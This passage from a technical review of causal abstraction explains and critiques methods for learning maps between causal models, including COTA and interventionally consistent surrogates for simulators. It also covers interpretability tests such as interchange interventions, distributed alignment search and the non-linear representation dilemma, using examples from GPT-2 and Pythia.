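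There are also reasons to discount the second row. Two of the three French gaps, 75 and 200 micrometres, were outside the range of the Warwick measurements, so Zennaro and colleagues extrapolated the Warwick data to those gaps. They also describe learning the map from all the French data, including the held-out gap. If they did not relearn it without the held-out gap for each test, the transferred data already reflected the measurements being predicted.

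The learned map for the gap looks sensible because it sends equal gaps to each other and keeps the rest roughly in order. The map for the mass is harder to interpret because the data do not determine where it should send pairs of readings that never occur, such as the lowest bin at one place and the highest at the other.

### Only graphs and samples known

COTA does not need the models' probability tables. It uses optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty for moving probability. For each low-level intervention and its high-level counterpart, COTA computes a transport plan, a table of how much probability moves from each low-level outcome (row) to each high-level outcome (column). The row totals must match the low-level distribution, and the column totals must match the high-level one. Dividing each entry by its row total turns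 the plan into a map, which may be random.

The two labs from earlier show how flexible such a map is. Under do(smoking = 0), 10% of people have cancer in Lab A's model and 60% have bad health in Lab B's. A plan can match these figures by sending everyone with cancer and 56% of those without it to bad health. Under do(smoking = 1), it must send 70% of those without cancer. Because τ acts on joint outcomes, it can use one percentage for non-smokers and the other for smokers. It then has zero error for both interventions, although Lab B's figures are as wrong as before. A low error is therefore weaker evidence for a random map than for a deterministic one.

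If COTA computed each plan separately, it would ignore the fact that all the low-level distributions come from one model, and likewise for the high-level ones. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for deriving the effects of interventions, links them. For every outcome x that agrees with do(b),

P(x | do(b)) = P(x) / ∏ᵢ P(bᵢ | direct causes of Bᵢ),

and all other outcomes have probability zero. For example, 6.4% of people in Lab A's model smoke and have both tar and cancer. Dividing by the 20% who smoke gives 32%, the probability of that outcome under do(smoking = 1). COTA adds a penalty when the plans' totals violate this relation.

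As Felekis and colleagues write the objective, however, the penalty depends only on those totals, which the transport constraints already fix to the observed frequencies. The penalty can therefore change the plans only if the solver enforces the totals loosely. An approximate version of COTA compares individual entries, which avoids the problem. Felekis and colleagues report higher errors when the penalty's weight is close to zero. On the example with smoking, tar and cancer, though, COTA's error was 0.010 ± 0.005, against 0.013 ± 0.002 for separate plans with the same cost. The gap was clearer on the larger LUCAS model, where COTA's error was 0.263 and the best alternative's was 0.294.

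The intervention map determines the cost of moving probability from a low-level outcome x to a high-level outcome x′. The cost is the number of listed interventions minus the number for which x agrees with the intervention and x′ agrees with its counterpart. If the list for the labs contains doing nothing, do(smoking = 0) and do(smoking = 1), then sending a non-smoker to a non-smoker has cost 1, and sending a non-smoker to a smoker has cost 2. Cancer and health do not affect the cost, because no intervention in this list sets them.

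This explains why the causal cost works badly when the list of interventions is short. Felekis and colleagues compared it with the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two outcomes differ. With interventions on smoking, the error was 0.010 for the causal cost and 0.087 for the Hamming cost. With only two interventions, both on tar, the Hamming cost did slightly better (0.229 against 0.249). It did much better on the battery data (0.220 against 0.379).

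COTA's objective is convex in the plans, so the solver can find the optimal plans, whereas the joint method can stop at a local optimum. COTA then averages over the plans to get the final map, which is not guaranteed to be optimal.

On the three battery tasks, COTA's mean squared errors were 1.40 ± 1.39, 0.19 ± 0.04 and 0.80 ± 0.55, all lower than those of the joint method. Felekis and colleagues conclude that COTA is better, but the first task uses no transferred data, so the map cannot explain the drop from 1.86 to 1.40. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must explain it, and may also explain part of the improvement on the other tasks.

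### The map known, the high-level model learned

Agent-based simulators model each person, firm or household separately, which makes them slow. A policymaker may want a surrogate, a faster model that predicts only totals such as the number of infections. Here τ is known, because it just computes the totals. The surrogate has to be learned, and so does the intervention map ω, because a simulator's settings may have no exact equivalent in the surrogate.

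Dyer and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2024 as *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, learn both by minimising an expected error,

E_{ι∼η} [ KL( τ(P_ι) ‖ Q_{ω(ι)} ) ].

P_ι is the simulator's distribution under intervention ι, Q_{ω(ι)} is the surrogate's distribution under the matching intervention ω(ι), and η is a probability distribution over interventions. The policymaker can give more weight in η to the policies under consideration. Training repeatedly draws an intervention from η, runs the simulator under it, computes the totals, and adjusts the surrogate and ω to make those totals more probable under the surrogate.

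An average can hide large errors for particular interventions, so Dyer and colleagues also prove that the probability that an intervention drawn from η has a divergence of at least ε is at most the average cross-entropy divided by ε. The cross-entropy is easy to estimate from simulator runs, but it includes the simulator's own randomness as well as the surrogate's error. In their experiment, the best surrogate's average cross-entropy was about 1,990 on runs that included lockdowns, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative for any ε below that figure.

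The experiment simulates an epidemic on a square grid, with one person per cell. At each step, a susceptible person with k infected neighbours catches the disease with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. Infected people recover with probability β, and recovered people become susceptible again with probability γ. A lockdown sets α to zero for a few steps, starting between steps 5 and 10. The map τ counts the susceptible, infected and recovered people. The map ω uses a neural network to translate α, β and γ into the surrogate's parameters, and keeps the timing of the lockdown the same.

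Dyer and colleagues tried three surrogates: standard epidemic equations, a recurrent neural network (a network that processes a sequence step by step), and a combination of the two. They trained each one with and without lockdowns. Both kinds of training included interventions on the starting conditions and the parameters, so the comparison isolates the effect of training on lockdowns. The table gives the median mean squared error over five repeats, on a common scale.

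| Surrogate | Tested with lockdowns: trained with / without them | Tested without lockdowns: trained with / without them |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | 8.15 / 22.39 | 18.42 / 4.36 |
| Neural network | 3.48 / 49.44 | 4.13 / 2.95 |
| Equations and network | 3.35 / 18.47 | 3.59 / 2.52 |

Leaving lockdowns out of training made the errors on the lockdown test about 3 to 14 times as large. In one example, the combined surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, while in the simulator the lockdown reduced them.

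Training on lockdowns, however, makes the surrogates less accurate on runs without them. Dyer and colleagues call this loss minor, which is fair for the two surrogates with a neural network, but the error more than quadrupled for the surrogate that uses the equations alone. That surrogate has no trainable parts, so training can only adjust ω, and one translation of the parameters apparently cannot suit both situations. The test lockdowns had the same length and range of starting times as those in training, so the experiment does not show how the surrogates would handle a new kind of policy.

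### Linear maps and changed populations

Several later works restrict the map to linear functions, which lets them drop other assumptions. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) proves that if both models are also linear, the low-level variables behind each high-level variable must form separate blocks that follow the high-level causal order. In a chain from smoking through tar to cancer, for instance, smoking and cancer cannot form one block while tar forms another. The paper also gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the models' coefficients for a linear map to be an abstraction. These results narrow the search when the high-level model is unknown.

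*Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) drops the joint method's requirement of fully known models. Its principle is that embedding the high-level model's causal knowledge in the low-level model and then abstracting it should return the same knowledge. For a linear map with matrix T, this requires an embedding matrix E with TE equal to the identity. If T averages two measurements, E can copy the average into both, and averaging the copies returns the original number. Every surjective linear map has such an E, so a modeller still needs data or other knowledge to choose among maps. The paper formulates the learning problem for abstractions in general but develops algorithms only for linear ones.

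All these methods can fail when the population changes. Suppose two low-level measurements almost always agree in the training data, but the high-level variable depends on only one of them. A map that uses the wrong one fits the training data just as well but fits worse in a population where the two differ. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* guards against this by choosing the linear map τ with the smallest worst-case error over all noise distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance ε of the observed one. Setting ε = 0 assumes a fixed population. A larger ε protects against bigger changes, and the paper derives bounds to guide the choice of ε.

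In the paper's experiments, this method did better than existing ones when the noise changed and when the assumed model structure or ω was partly wrong. The user must still supply ω, and the method assumes that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. It considers the worst case only over the noise and still averages the error over interventions.

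## Testing whether a neural network carries out a given algorithm

Atticus Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The trained network is the low-level SCM, with one variable for each activation (a neuron's output), and a proposed algorithm is the high-level SCM. The abstraction map, called an alignment in this field, assigns a group of activations to each variable of the algorithm and translates their values into a value of that variable. If the map is consistent, the algorithm describes both the answers the network gives and how it computes them.

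### Swapping activations between two runs

The basic test is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input with some activations taken from a run on another. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, study a network that adds three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. One candidate algorithm first computes P = X + Y and then the output O = P + Z. To test whether certain activations hold P:

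1. Run the network on a source input, say (5, 6, 7), and record those activations.
2. Run it on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the same activations with the recorded ones.
3. Do the same in the algorithm. P comes from the source and is 11, Z comes from the base and is 3, so the output is 14.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the outputs agree. If the network otherwise adds correctly, its output depends on what the activations hold:

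| The activations hold | Output in the example | Accuracy over random pairs of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 14 | 100% |
| only X | 10 | 10% |
| X + Y + Z | 18 | 10% |
| nothing relevant | 6 | 6.7% |

The wrong hypotheses score above zero because some pairs of inputs give the same output whether the hypothesis is right or wrong. For example, copying only X gives the right output whenever the two inputs have the same Y. On a task with yes-or-no answers, a wrong alignment can reach about 50% by chance. Activations that hold X and Y separately also score 100%, because copying both numbers copies their sum. To find out whether the network has already added them, a tester must also try to change X alone.

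*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses ordinary runs to determine which value of P the activations stand for, so the tester does not have to write down the translation. For example, the activations recorded on (5, 6, 7) stand for P = 11 because the algorithm computes 11 on that input. If an input with a different P produced the same activations, no consistent translation would exist and the alignment would fail.

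A small hand-built network illustrates an exact match. It takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal shapes or both contain unequal ones. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Four neurons in the first hidden layer represent the first check, and four represent the second. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to combine a base input with one source input and 81³ = 531,441 ways to combine it with two. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

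### From single neurons to directions

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts tested networks trained on language inference, the task of judging how a premise relates to a hypothesis. The algorithm computed the relation between matching phrases before the relation between whole sentences. For each variable of the algorithm and each location in a network, they took 1,000 examples and linked two of them if swapping their activations in either direction gave the output the algorithm predicts. They then looked for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other, because the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network on such a set. On one of these sets, the fourth representation above an adjective in the premise held the relation between the two sentences' object phrases.

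This criterion is strict, since a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same set. Later work mostly reports accuracy instead.

Swapping neurons also fails when a network spreads a variable over several of them. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network computes whether two binary inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°. The network then undoes the rotation and outputs 1 only if the resulting values sum to exactly 2. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first input from the source should change the output to 1. Copying the first neuron instead gives a sum of 2.20, so the output stays at 0. If the tester undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate and rotates back, the sum is 2 and the output is 1.

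Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such a rotation. The tester chooses a layer with n activations and a number k of directions that should hold the variable. These directions are the rows of a k × n matrix R, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. If h_base and h_source are the layer's activations in the two runs, the swap replaces h_base with

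h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base).

The intervention changes only the k chosen directions in the layer. The network then computes its output, and gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to make the algorithm's output more probable. Finally, the tester measures accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many directions to use. In 2023, Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on a simple numerical reasoning task (Zhang, 2024, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*). They found alignments for Boolean variables that still held when they varied the inputs and the context.

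### When an algorithm fits only part of the time

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add the three numbers without error, then used DAS to look for intermediate results in each layer. They could locate X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the hypotheses fitted partially. X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use X, but not Z, when it processes Y.

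An algorithm that computes the whole sum in one step scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones where the numbers were still separate. Like the one-value model, it is consistent but uninformative, because it describes no intermediate step.

An accuracy of, say, 70% could mean that the algorithm is right for most inputs or that it is a misleading description of all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine several algorithms and assign each input to one of them. For each candidate algorithm, their procedure starts with the inputs whose swaps succeed most often and adds more until the group's accuracy would fall below a chosen threshold. The candidate with the largest group keeps its group, and the procedure repeats with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end go to the uninformative one-step algorithm. The strength of the combination is the share of inputs assigned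 to the other algorithms.

GPT-2's second task was to evaluate short logical expressions, with only 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 100%, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, single algorithms covered all the inputs. Combining algorithms also increased coverage on the addition task at thresholds of 90% and above.

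Some of this gain comes from selection, because the procedure chooses the groups using the same swaps that it then scores, and it scores only swaps between inputs in the same group. It also produces a list of inputs, not a rule for when the network uses each algorithm. A rule such as "X is at most 3" would be better evidence if it still worked on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

### How the two lines of work differ

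| | Zennaro's group | Geiger's group |
|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | both models, or only graphs and samples | the whole network and a proposed algorithm |
| Models | probabilistic | deterministic |
| Interventions | any values of the chosen variables | values that activations take on some input |
| Comparison | distance between distributions | whether two outputs agree |
| Summary | usually the largest error | usually the average |
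| Learned | mostly maps between values | the directions that hold each variable |

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* points out the first difference: researchers in interpretability know the low-level model perfectly, while in causal inference it approximates a reality they cannot access. A tester can set any activation in a network to any value and observe the result, and so doesn't need to estimate the effects of interventions from limited data, which the battery experiments required.

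When both models are deterministic, the Jensen-Shannon distance for a given base and source is 0 if their outputs agree and 0.833 if they don't. The average distance is then 0.833 times the share of failures (one minus the accuracy). The distance is more informative if the tester uses the network's output probabilities. Suppose that after a swap the network gives the correct answer, 14, a probability of 40% and every other answer less. This is a full success when measured by accuracy, but the distance from an algorithm that always answers 14 is 0.524.

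In another respect, accuracy is the stricter measure. Suppose a network outputs P + (11 − Z) after the swap instead of P + Z. If Z is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, so is 11 − Z. The effect of P on the output then has the same distribution in both models, so the IC error for that pair is zero. The accuracy is also zero, because 11 − Z never equals Z. An assessment set that includes the joint effect of P and Z on the output would reveal the mistake.

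The choice between average and worst case matters as much here as it did for cholesterol. If a network fails only when the source has X = Y = 10, its accuracy is 99%, but its largest error is the maximum, 0.833. Geiger and colleagues' theory, published in a journal in 2025, allows either choice. A tester defines an approximate abstraction by choosing a measure of similarity between high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the results. Interchange intervention accuracy is the average score when equal outputs score 1 and all others score 0.

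In one example, Geiger and colleagues compare ordinary addition with a coarse model that first rounds each number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 and 25, the coarse model gives 10 + 20 = 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The error averages 4.5 over all pairs and is never more than 10. They let the user choose how to combine errors across inputs, since some inputs may need a perfectly faithful explanation for safety reasons while others matter less.

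Interventional information loss (IIL) would also check whether the activations hold more than the sum, which accuracy does not. Suppose the activations hold X and Y separately, with one pattern for each pair of numbers. Ten pairs add up to 11, so mapping P = 11 back to the network spreads the probability over ten patterns, although the input (5, 6, 7) produces only one. The IIL is then 0.725. It would be zero if the activations held only the sum, with one pattern for each value. The IC error is zero and the accuracy is 100% in both cases. However, IIL measures what the activations contain, whether or not the network uses it, so it would also penalise a network that stored unrelated, unused information alongside the sum.

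Choosing an assessment set would help with algorithms that have several steps, because the set can include the effect of one intermediate variable on the next, while accuracy depends only on the final output. The joint method would need more adaptation, because a tester would first have to sort the activations into bins.

All of these network tests require somebody to propose the algorithm. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) tries to learn it from the low-level variables alone. The paper assumes that a few hidden factors carry all the causal links between those variables, and that each factor has at least one cause and one effect not shared with any other factor. Under these assumptions, the data determine which variables each factor connects. On simulated data with linear links into or out of the factors, the learned factors had an average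 correlation of 0.83 with the true ones.

They also applied the method to five small networks that decide whether a number is divisible by 6. A person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3, so the learned factors can be compared with those two properties. Even a close match would be indirect evidence, because nobody knows whether the networks solve the task that way.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

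DAS considers only rotations, but the definition of an abstraction allows any one-to-one transformation of a layer's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test trivial. A suitable transformation can match a network perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
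- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that, without rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

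The addition example shows how the proof works. Suppose the network never computes X + Y. Since each input produces distinct activations in the layer, a transformation can act as a lookup table that writes X + Y into one coordinate and keeps everything else in the others. Replacing that coordinate's value for (1, 2, 3) with its value for (5, 6, 7) creates a combination that no ordinary run produces. The transformation can therefore map this combination to any unused activations, including some that make the rest of the network output 14, so the alignment does the addition instead of the network. A rotation is far more constrained, because its values at a limited number of points determine its values everywhere else. COTA's random maps have a similar weakness.

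A lookup table may not work on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether flexible alignments can be learned. They first used the task with two pairs, replacing the shapes with vectors. When the alignment was a rotation, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which would suggest that the equality checks happen earlier. But a flexible non-linear alignment was almost perfectly accurate in every layer, so that conclusion depends on the type of alignment. The task has two possible answers, and the most flexible alignments reached over 80% accuracy even on randomly initialised networks.

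The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm chooses the answer using one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear alignments reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover these randomly initialised models because they do not solve the task, so the problem occurs in practice in more cases than the proof implies.

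One reply is to restrict the alignment, for example to rotations. In the largest Pythia model, rotations became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible alignment was nearly perfect from the start of training. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may partly learn the task themselves. A rotation would miss any variables that the network encodes non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues therefore want the theory to allow non-linear transformations, and treat the usefulness of any particular one as a hypothesis to test.

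Researchers had a similar debate about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe can learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the network. Proposed remedies included measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Both also apply to alignments. A randomly initialised network provides a further baseline. If the same type of alignment scores as well on that network as on the trained one, the score is not evidence of what training produced.

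Another response is to test whether the alignment generalises. In the Pythia experiments, the flexible alignments worked on new pairs of sentences, so holding out pairs did not expose the problem. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test sentences was low. An alignment that had found the variable for word order should work for any names, so a tester should hold out whatever the proposed algorithm treats as interchangeable.
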